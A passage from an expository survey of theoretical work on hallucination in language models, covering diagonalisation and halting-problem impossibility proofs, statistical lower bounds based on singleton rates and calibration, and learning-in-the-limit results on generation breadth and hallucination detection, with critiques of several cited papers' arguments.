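A model avoids hallucination if, after some finite amount of training, it reaches a state in which it answers every possible string correctly. The definition allows training to use any finite number of error-free examples and take any finite time, but a trained model that answers even one of the infinitely many strings incorrectly still counts as hallucinating.

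### Building a truth that every model misses

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In an invented example, three models answer three questions about the museum.

| | Opening year | Adult price in euros | Free entry below age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1974 | 13 | 7 |
| Model B | 1975 | 12 | 7 |
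| Model C | 1975 | 13 | 6 |
| Constructed truth | 1975 | 13 | 7 |

The proof constructs the truth by adding 1 to A's answer to the first question, B's to the second and C's to the third. A is then wrong about the year, B about the price and C about the age. The same rule makes any three models wrong on at least one question each, whatever they answer, without using the museum's passage. The passage gives 1974, 12 and 6, so the only answer from each model that counts as a hallucination is also its only answer that is faithful to the passage.

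A fourth model that answered 1975, 13 and 7 would be right every time, and making it err would take a fourth question. Xu and colleagues therefore use infinite lists. They number all strings s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, put every state of every model into one numbered list, and define f(sᵢ) as a string that differs from entry i's answer to sᵢ. More training doesn't help a model, because each new state is another entry with a string that it gets wrong. The training pairs depend on f, so a complete list needs an entry for every finite training set that a model could receive, and a program can number those sets too.

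A small change to the definition of f makes every entry wrong infinitely often. If f(sᵢ) differs from the answers that entries 0 through i give on sᵢ, then entry k is wrong on sₖ and every later string.

| Result | Models it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | All models on a list that a program can produce | One computable truth defeats them all at least once |
| Theorem 2 | The same | One computable truth defeats them all on infinitely many inputs |
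| Theorem 3 | Any single computable model | Some computable truth defeats it on infinitely many inputs |
| Corollary 1 | Any single computable model | It cannot prevent itself from hallucinating |

Theorems 1 and 2 cover all models whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in input length, which according to Xu and colleagues includes every existing language model. The truth that these models all get wrong somewhere is still computable, because a program can run entry i on sᵢ and return a different answer. Some program therefore answers every question in that world correctly, but it isn't on the list. No program can list all the computable functions that always finish, so Theorem 3 applies to each model separately and allows a different truth for each.

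The corollary applies to methods such as asking a model to reason step by step or to check its own answer. A model combined with its own check is still one computable function from questions to answers, so it must err for some ground truth. The same is true of several models voting, or of a generator joined to a detector, if the system must always give an answer.

### From the formal world to real tasks

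Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is some possible ground truth that it gets wrong. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it, but this doesn't follow, because they don't prove that every model gets the actual ground truth wrong. In grounded generation, the source determines which answers are faithful, so the correct answer can't be chosen to differ from whatever the model gives.

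An example from Xu and colleagues shows how much freedom the proof needs in choosing the correct answer. A model learns how some items, such as films, rank and must then say which of two new films ranks higher. They define the correct ranking of the new pair as the opposite of the model's answer. The training data contained nothing about either film, so no person or program could have done better than guess.

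They also prove that if a program can list a class of truths, some model can learn any truth in that class perfectly from a finite training set. Their example of a learnable task is returning the nth character of a string. In tests from December 2023 to May 2024, five models, including versions of Llama and GPT-4, could all return the first character, but none reliably returned the fifth character of a 256-character string. The impossibility theorem does not rule out success on this task, so these failures must have had another cause.

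Some natural tasks have proven limits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters made from a and b, so a model limited to polynomial time can't list them all when n is large. None of the five models managed the list for n = 7. The theoretical limit doesn't explain these failures, because it concerns growth as n increases, and the list for n = 7 has only 128 strings, or 896 characters.

Another of their examples is that no program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic (a formal language that can express "for all" and "there exists"), whether one entails the other. A perfect detector for every source and claim written in that language is therefore impossible. Checking the claim "12 euros for everyone" against a price list with an exception for children takes far less logic.

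### The halting problem

One objection to *Hallucination is Inevitable* is that the correct answers in its proof were defined so that the model would get them wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) avoids this objection by using the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question, known as the halting problem, correctly in every case.

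Suppose a model must answer "halts" or "doesn't halt" when asked whether any given program halts on a given input. If it were always right, it would be the program that Turing proved impossible. If it were wrong on only finitely many questions, a programmer could add a table of corrections and produce that same impossible program. The model must therefore be wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answers here don't depend on the model.

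Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, regards worst-case results of this kind as an immediate consequence of classical theorems, and notes that they do not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. An undecidable problem can also be solved in particular cases. For example, software tools can determine whether many ordinary programs stop, and can report when they are unable to tell.

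### Whether Banerjee and colleagues' steps hold

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, make the stronger claim that every stage, from training to fact-checking, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, whatever the model's design. Their proofs rely on the halting problem and the closely related acceptance problem (deciding whether a program accepts a given input), but none of the steps establishes the claim.

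**Training data.** They consider a model that says some facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, they still count it as one, because nothing in the training data can verify it. But the argument assumes that the model makes the statement, so it doesn't show that any model must hallucinate. A finite dataset leaves out some facts, but a missing fact causes an error only if the model answers anyway.

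The argument about retrieval represents correct retrieval as a program M that accepts only the correct string. It relies on the claim that a test for such programs would solve the acceptance problem, because one could decide whether M accepts x by testing whether M accepts only x and taking "no" to mean that it doesn't accept x. This is a mistake, because M may accept x along with other strings.

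The proof can be repaired by building from M a program M′ that rejects everything except x and treats x as M does. M′ accepts only x exactly when M accepts x, so a test for "accepts only x" would solve the acceptance problem. The repaired proof shows that no program can check every possible program for correct retrieval, but it doesn't show that any particular model retrieves the wrong string. A program that looks up words in a sorted list can be right every time. The paper's argument about understanding a user's intention uses the same definition and has the same gap.

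An idealised language model with unlimited memory and no limit on output length can simulate any program, so no general method can predict whether such a model will stop writing. In practice, as Xu and colleagues note, generation stops after a fixed number of steps if the model hasn't already produced a stopping token.

Banerjee and colleagues then infer that a model whose output nobody can predict could generate anything, including hallucinations. A counterexample is a program that runs another program and prints "The museum opened in 1974" after each step. No general method can predict when programs of this kind will stop, yet they never print anything else.

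A better argument that the probability of error is non-zero relies on random sampling, not halting. A generator that samples tokens usually gives every token some chance, so any false sentence could appear. The probability of a false sentence may be negligible, and an operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, though that token may still be wrong.

One proof about fact-checking assumes an ideal model B that answers every prompt perfectly, and defines a hallucination as any difference in characters from B's answer. By this standard, "€12" is a hallucination if B wrote "12 euros". The proof concludes that no checker can turn every answer from an ordinary model into B's answer in a finite number of steps. But the checker receives B as an input, so it can run B on the prompt and return the result. The proof's contradiction also comes from programs that may never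 produce an answer, whereas a fact-checker starts with a finished answer.

Their practical demonstration has a similar problem. They prompted chatbots from three companies to write a text with a countdown sentence every five words before the end, continuing until no more could be added. There is always room for another, so the response they expect is infinitely long. The chatbots failed to produce it because every text they can write is finite, but a model could correctly reply that the task has no end.

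Checking an answer against a supplied source is easier than checking it against the world. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that no signal inside a model can certify factual truth in the worst case. However, checking whether an answer stays within supplied evidence requires only the answer and the evidence, and the paper proves that a program can do this under certain conditions. Despite the title, its impossibility theorems concern unjustified confidence when parts of a model compete or disagree, not whether the resulting answer is false.

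### What the theorem counts as a hallucination

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) accepts the theorems of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli as formally valid but rejects their definition of hallucination. The definition covers every kind of error, including an answer that was true when the model learned it but is now out of date. It also allows only one correct output, so "It opened in 1974" and "The museum opened in 1974" can't both count as correct.

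The proof also works when an input has several right answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones. They still construct a single truth for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. This is stronger than Theorem 3, in which the truth can depend on the model. But this truth is not computable, since any program that computed it would be a model that never erred.

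The proof fails if "I don't know" counts as a correct answer to every question, because a model that always gives this answer never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that once a model answers any question outside its training data, there is a formal world in which it hallucinates. In Imamura's analysis, allowing abstention turns the impossibility into a limit on how many questions a model can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

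Bowen Xu also objects that real prompts and answers have limited lengths. There are then finitely many prompts, and in theory a training set could contain them all. This is correct but of little practical help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

### Erring on some input and erring often

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But infinitely many failures can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and gets all the rest wrong would fail on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error about once in a million questions (1/2²⁰).

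Suzuki and colleagues build their reply on this distinction. They define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable answer to an input drawn at random from the inputs it receives in use. They prove that, with enough suitable training data, this probability can be brought as close to zero as desired. They assume that:

- every input has at least one acceptable answer;
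- the training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in use;
- every answer in the training data is acceptable.

They assume nothing about grammar, meaning or the truth function, which need not be computable. Their result needs this generality to answer the diagonal argument, which also allows any truth function.

The proof uses a program that memorises its training data. It returns the stored answer for any input in that data and an empty string for any other. Suppose the target is a hallucination probability below ε.

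1. Choose a length n such that inputs longer than n have a total probability of at most ε/2. Such a length always exists, because the probabilities of all lengths add up to 1.
2. Let K be the number of possible strings up to length n. Call one of these strings rare if its probability is below ε/(2K). There are at most K rare strings, so their total probability is below ε/2.
3. A string that is not rare is missing from m training examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε/(2K))ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−mε/(2K)).
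4. There are at most K such strings, so the probability that any of them is missing is at most K × e^(−mε/(2K)). This approaches zero as m grows.

If none is missing, the program can fail only on long or rare inputs, whose total probability is below ε. It still fails on infinitely many inputs if the truth is the one Suzuki and colleagues constructed. The theorems are compatible because the diagonal argument concerns the number of inputs on which the program fails, while this one concerns their total probability.

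An operator who knows the distribution of input lengths can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Without that knowledge, some finite number is still enough, but the operator can't tell beforehand what it is.

If inputs are made from 26 letters and a space, and at most 0.5% of them are longer than ten characters, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of up to ten characters. The bound in step 4 then requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ examples to bring the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a better learner can't avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, because for any learning method given too few examples, some truth and distribution will make it fail. They therefore conclude that a theory of models trained on realistic amounts of data has to assume something about the structure of language.

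The assumption that training inputs match those in use is also strong. Bowen Xu argues that it fails in an open world, where new situations arise and old regularities stop holding, so some errors from generalising are unavoidable. The argument extends to detectors, which also judge cases unlike their training data. A detector can still catch many of a generator's errors if the two tend to fail on different cases. We can't infer from the argument how often either will fail.

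Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithms, not computability. Their proof supports this as a reply to the diagonal argument, because the limit in that argument holds even when errors are negligibly rare. But it doesn't show that anyone could collect the data needed to make errors that rare. Estimating how often a model must err after realistic training requires a different kind of proof, based on the statistics of its training data.

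## Statistical lower bounds on errors after pretraining

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model fitted closely to its training text must invent such facts at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of them that appear exactly once in that text. Unlike the diagonal argument, this proof gives a rate of error.

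### Facts that appear once

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and the model then uses the same probabilities to write. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But if the same model writes a sentence of this kind, including the name, place and day, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

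The proof assumes that each training document states one fact. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Suppose ten documents give birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a local politician's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone who appears in no other document. The monofact rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four birthdays appear only once.

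This rate estimates the probability that the next document from the same source will contain a fact missing from the training text, which statisticians call the missing mass. If someone removed one of the ten documents at random, the chance that its fact appeared in none of the other nine would be exactly 20%, so the next document should contain a new fact about 20% of the time. The method of estimating the missing mass from single occurrences goes back to Alan Turing.

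A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, gives statements about as much probability as they have in the source of the training text. It must therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

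where n is the number of documents. The third term is negligible for lunches, because a person could have eaten almost anything almost anywhere. It is not negligible for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, it comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is useless at any monofact rate below that.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result that applies to birthdays, allows for prompts and abstention, and covers errors of any kind. Their proof compares writing a response with the simpler task of deciding whether a given response is valid.

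They divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the "is it valid" problem, half the examples come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors chosen at random. A classifier has to label each example as valid or not. Any language model can do this. It computes the probability of generating the response and labels the response valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 of their *Nature* paper then states that

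error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of examples that the model labels wrongly when it acts as a classifier. Pure guessing gives 50%, which the factor of 2 turns into 100%.
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid responses to errors. For one person's birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or 0.55%.
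- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates responses with a probability above 1/|E| and how often those same responses occur in the training text.

Three hypothetical models illustrate the terms. Each must give the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training text, and the source of that text always gives the true date.

| Model's behaviour | 2 × misclassification | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
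|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any of 365 dates with equal probability | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100.3% | 100% | Below zero | 100% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | Below zero | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that guesses evenly. The other two are badly miscalibrated, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. One of these is always wrong and the other never is, so miscalibration makes it possible to avoid errors but does not ensure it.

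### Why the theorem holds

The proof considers responses above and below the cut-off of 1/|E| separately.

Above the cut-off, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification examples, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. They therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

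Below the cut-off, the classifier's only mistakes are rejecting valid responses. Suppose these responses make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the classification examples. By the definition of δ, the model must generate responses from below the cut-off at least 30% − δ of the time. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least 30% − δ − |V|/|E|, are errors. Adding this bound to the one for responses above the cut-off gives the theorem.

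The version with prompts works the same way, except that it replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose 70% of the training text lies above the cut-off, but the model generates such text only 60% of the time. Raising the probabilities of all those responses by the same small factor would lower the training loss. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every possible response the same probability satisfies it.

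### The singleton rate and Theorem 3

To bound the error rate on birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need a model's minimum error rate on the classification task. They assume arbitrary facts, where each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. In the training text, each prompt is followed by either that answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, s, is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. It adapts the monofact rate to prompts and does not count abstentions as answers.

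Kalai and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that answers missing from the training text cannot influence training. One can therefore imagine that somebody draws them at random after training has finished. Whatever labels the classifier has already assigned, it will on average be right half the time on those prompts. Twice its misclassification rate is then at least about the missing mass, which s estimates. Combining this with the theorem for prompts gives Theorem 3, which holds with at least 99% probability:

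error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for random variation in which facts the training text includes. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, subtracting 2/364 (0.55%) and (35 + 82.9)/1,000 (11.8%) from 20% gives a lower bound of 7.7% − δ.

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for a simple calibrated model |
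|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | Below zero | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The *Nature* paper summarises this case by saying that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair approximation for a very large training set and a well-calibrated model. The theorem guarantees somewhat less, and it guarantees nothing when there are fewer than about 330,000 training examples.

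The last column comes from the second half of Theorem 3, which describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. If the model saw the answer to a prompt in training, it repeats that answer. For any other prompt, it abstains as often as the source of the training text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. The lower bound for calibrated models therefore can't be raised much above the singleton rate.

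This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. If the source answers 90% of questions about birthdays and abstains on the rest, a language model trained on it copies that rate, so it also answers 90% of the questions about people it has never read about. It would need to abstain on all of those, because it can't know the answers.

### Capitals, references and letters

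The capitals of countries appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound falls below zero. A negative bound gives no reason to expect errors, though it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong.

Invented references to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most references should appear more than once in the training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the facts well or has not fitted them well. A database built from the same text would be more reliable.

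*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) supports this explanation by proving that a model with too little memory to store every fact exactly must give some non-facts the same high confidence as real ones. Small networks trained on random strings behaved as the theorem predicts, and so did a language model fine-tuned on synthetic identifiers and real ISBNs (book numbers). Training that put more weight on recognising facts also made the networks accept more non-facts. The result fits invented references well, since a made-up title can look just like a real one.

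Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example of a poor model, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same predictions for both prompts, even though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong on them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

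Poor models can also fail when the answer is in the prompt. In OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same work, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, avoided this error by spelling out the word and counting its single D. The error is unrelated to the singleton rate.

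### Experiments with monofacts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

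A slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. But the monofact rate alone would have overestimated the hallucination rate by a factor of two. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat it as qualitative.

They then deliberately miscalibrated four small language models by fine-tuning them on invented biographies and repeating a few many times, so that the models became overconfident about those few.

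| Model | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Fewer hallucinations | Little change |
| GPT2-Medium, GPT2-Large | More hallucinations | 8–10% fewer hallucinations |

In the most favourable example, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%. The GPT-2 results are much weaker, but they are more relevant to current generators, most of which share GPT-2's design. They also confirm that miscalibration can increase errors as well as reduce them.

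Part of the improvement may reflect a narrower range of output. The hallucination rate is measured on biographies that the model writes freely, so a model that keeps returning to a few people whose biographies were repeated in training will score better without having learned more facts. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about level after the repetition began, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so its publication is not an independent endorsement of their theory.

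### Testing the assumptions

**Error-free data.** The result assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, which rules out bad data as the cause of the model's errors. Real training text contains many mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because pretrained models also copy falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a separate bound for noisy data, in which a fixed share of false statements keeps the hallucination rate above zero even with unlimited text.

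**Arbitrary facts.** This assumption limits the result more. Kalai and Vempala require every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true, though they also prove weaker bounds for when the probabilities differ somewhat. They acknowledge that people have habits and that one fact can imply another. A model that has read about thousands of museums could guess that an unfamiliar one closes on Mondays and would often be right, but it could not guess the year the museum opened in the same way.

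In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use a different assumption for scientific claims. They suppose that some unseen statements form a "frontier" of claims that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If every statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws from it should produce as many discoveries as hallucinations. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Training sets with more monofacts led to more correct proposals. A high monofact rate therefore leads a model to generate more new statements, and how many of them are false depends on the subject.

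Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating in the 2024 framework, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests otherwise. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true ones are rare, almost everything new that the model produces is false, whether or not it is calibrated. If the number of facts is at most a thousandth of the number of unseen statements, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the innovation rate consists of hallucinations.

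In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by producing no new statements. That conclusion depends heavily on the framework, which counts every statement outside the source of the training text as false and does not include "I don't know" as a reply that is always safe. Das and Srivastava also point out that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while the model continues to produce new statements.

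### Models after further training

The theorems apply to any language model, but they give only a weak lower bound on errors when δ is large. Developers train nearly every model further after pretraining, which can move its probabilities away from those of the pretraining text. OpenAI's preprint reproduces a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Because the model chose among four options instead of writing freely, the test only illustrates the kind of change that the theory allows.

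Kalai and colleagues go further and conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This need not be a defect, because δ compares what the model writes with what the training text contains. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday has a large δ because such answers are rarer in the training text, but it could still judge perfectly well how likely each date is to be right.

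Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system would be of limited use, but it would never hallucinate. Their argument about tests that reward guessing is separate and does not follow from the theorems.

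### Systems with retrieval

Retrieval can solve the singleton problem for a particular question. If a search finds the one obituary that gives a person's birthday, the model doesn't need to have memorised the date. If the search finds nothing, the model has to abstain or guess. OpenAI's preprint says that its analysis covers models with search, but that search may not help with miscounted letters or other answers that contradict the prompt.

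The version of Theorem 1 with prompts formally covers a prompt that contains a source, but the bound is high only if the model is bad at distinguishing valid responses from errors. When the museum's passage gives the year as 1974, a competent model assigns that year a high probability and every other year a low one, so its misclassification rate and the bound are both close to zero. A long or confusing source could raise the misclassification rate, but the theorem doesn't show by how much, and a better model could lower it.

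Kalai and Vempala say they know of no clear statistical argument that hallucinations must occur when a model works from a given source. They reason that outputs can be checked against the source and discarded if they fail. This assumes a reliable check, and current detectors fall well short of that. The errors that detectors miss reflect a practical limit of current methods, and the singleton rate does not explain them.

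## Proofs that breadth costs validity and that detection needs labelled errors

A system that discards unsupported outputs needs a detector that has learned to recognise them. Two results in learning theory, the study of what can be learned from examples, concern hallucination. In many settings, a generator that can produce every valid output must also produce invalid ones. And a detector often can't learn to find errors from correct examples alone, but it can learn to find them from labelled errors.

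### Learning in the limit

Mark Gold introduced the framework in 1967, using "language" to mean any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. An adversary shows it the target's strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. Nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, it names the right language and keeps naming it.

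Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the difficulty with sequences of integers. A simplified version of their example has these candidates:

- P₀ contains 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- P₁ contains −1, 0, 1 and so on.
- Each further Pₖ starts at −k and continues upwards.
- Z contains every integer.

A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits the examples so far will identify any Pₖ once −k appears. But if the target is Z, lower numbers keep appearing, so the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

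No other rule works either. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names P₀, which it must eventually do because the target might be P₀. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner names P₁, then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is Z, but the learner names a wrong language infinitely often.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, each language needs a finite "tell-tale" set of its strings that no smaller language inside it contains in full. Z has no such set, because any finite set of integers fits inside some Pₖ.

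### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to output strings the adversary has not yet shown, and after some finite time all of its outputs must belong to the target. In the example, the largest number shown so far plus one is always a valid answer, because every candidate that fits the examples contains it. They proved that generation is possible for every countable family of infinite languages, meaning any family whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

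*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their algorithm. After n examples, the algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that contain all the examples, each a subset of the one before. It then takes the last member of the chain that is among the first n candidates on the list and outputs an unseen string from it. Candidates that lack one of the target's strings drop out when that string appears, so the target eventually joins the chain. Every later member is a subset of the target, so its strings are valid.

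This method loses breadth because the last member of the chain may be a very small part of the target. The rule "largest plus one" has the same weakness. If the target is Z, the rule never outputs a negative number once the adversary has shown 0.

### The cost of covering everything

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator trained on random samples from the target could avoid this trade-off. A generator is consistent if, as training data grows, the chance that it can output anything invalid or repeat a training string approaches zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string approaches one. A model that outputs only "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth.

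They prove that if a family is not identifiable in the limit, no generator of a very general kind can have both properties. To see why in the integer example, suppose a generator had both, and let m be the smallest number shown so far.

- If the target is Z, m − 1 is valid and unseen, so breadth requires that the generator can eventually output it.
- If the target is Pₖ, m eventually reaches −k, and consistency then requires that the generator cannot output m − 1.

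A learner could therefore name Z whenever the generator can output m − 1, and otherwise name the language that starts at m. Such a learner would identify every language in the family, which is impossible, so no such generator exists.

The proof requires a program that can check whether the generator can produce a given string. For a model that writes one token at a time, the program can go through the string and check that each token is possible. The theorem therefore covers today's language models, including those that call other software.

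However, the theorem counts a model as "able to output" any string with a probability above zero. A model that gives every token some probability therefore fails the consistency test, even if invalid strings have a total probability of one in a billion. This means the theorem gives no error rate, unlike the statistical bounds on pretrained models. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) does define a hallucination rate, for generators trained on a finite sample, and points out that breadth and a low hallucination rate are each trivial to achieve alone. A generator that can output any string has full breadth without training, and one that memorises its examples has a low hallucination rate.

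A museum assistant also has little need for breadth in this sense, since it needs only one supported answer to each question rather than the ability to produce all of them.

### Partial breadth and occasional errors

Later papers measure how much of the target a generator can cover by putting the target's strings in a fixed order and taking the share of the first n that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. Although a generator must give up validity to cover the target completely, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that it can eventually stop making errors and still cover at least half of the target by this measure. No generator can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat strings that the adversary has already shown.

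Deadlines make the conflict between breadth and validity worse. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to produce strings on time, not just eventually. Strong impossibility results then hold again for generators that must stop making errors, but a generator that keeps making sparse errors can achieve breadth.

However, allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make errors forever, but only at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a family that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. They also construct a family for which no amount of hallucination raises the breadth above zero. These families are uncountable, so they have too many members for each to have its own written description, which makes them less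 relevant to real languages than the countable families in the earlier theorems.

### Detection from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the framework to detectors. The target is the set of correct statements, and a second set, G, contains everything a language model outputs. The detector receives correct statements one at a time and can check whether any string is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside the target. They prove that this is possible exactly when the family is identifiable in the limit.

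Suppose the model in the integer example outputs every integer. It hallucinates if the target is any Pₖ, but not if the target is Z. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector's verdict is "hallucinates". The detector must eventually give this verdict because the target could be P₀. The adversary then shows −1 and continues as before. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is Z and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict.

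The general proof has two directions:

- **From identification to detection.** The detector runs a learner that identifies the target. It checks more and more strings, and flags the model if any of them is in G but not in the language that the learner names.
- **From detection to identification.** The learner treats each candidate language as if it were a model's output and runs the detector on it. Candidates that lack a correct string drop out when that string appears. Candidates that contain the target and extra strings always fit the examples, but the detector eventually flags them. The learner names the first candidate that passes both checks.

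Karbasi and colleagues also give an example in which they say detection is impossible, where the possible languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. This is a mistake, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the target language, so by their own theorem a detector exists. The proof doesn't depend on the example.

Correct examples never rule out a standard that is too permissive. To apply this to grounded generation, we can treat each string as a source paired with a claim, and the target as the set of supported pairs. A detector trained only on supported pairs would have no example to rule out a looser standard, such as one that lets an answer about a museum add ship models the source doesn't mention. A single pair labelled "unsupported" could rule that standard out.

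### What labelled errors add

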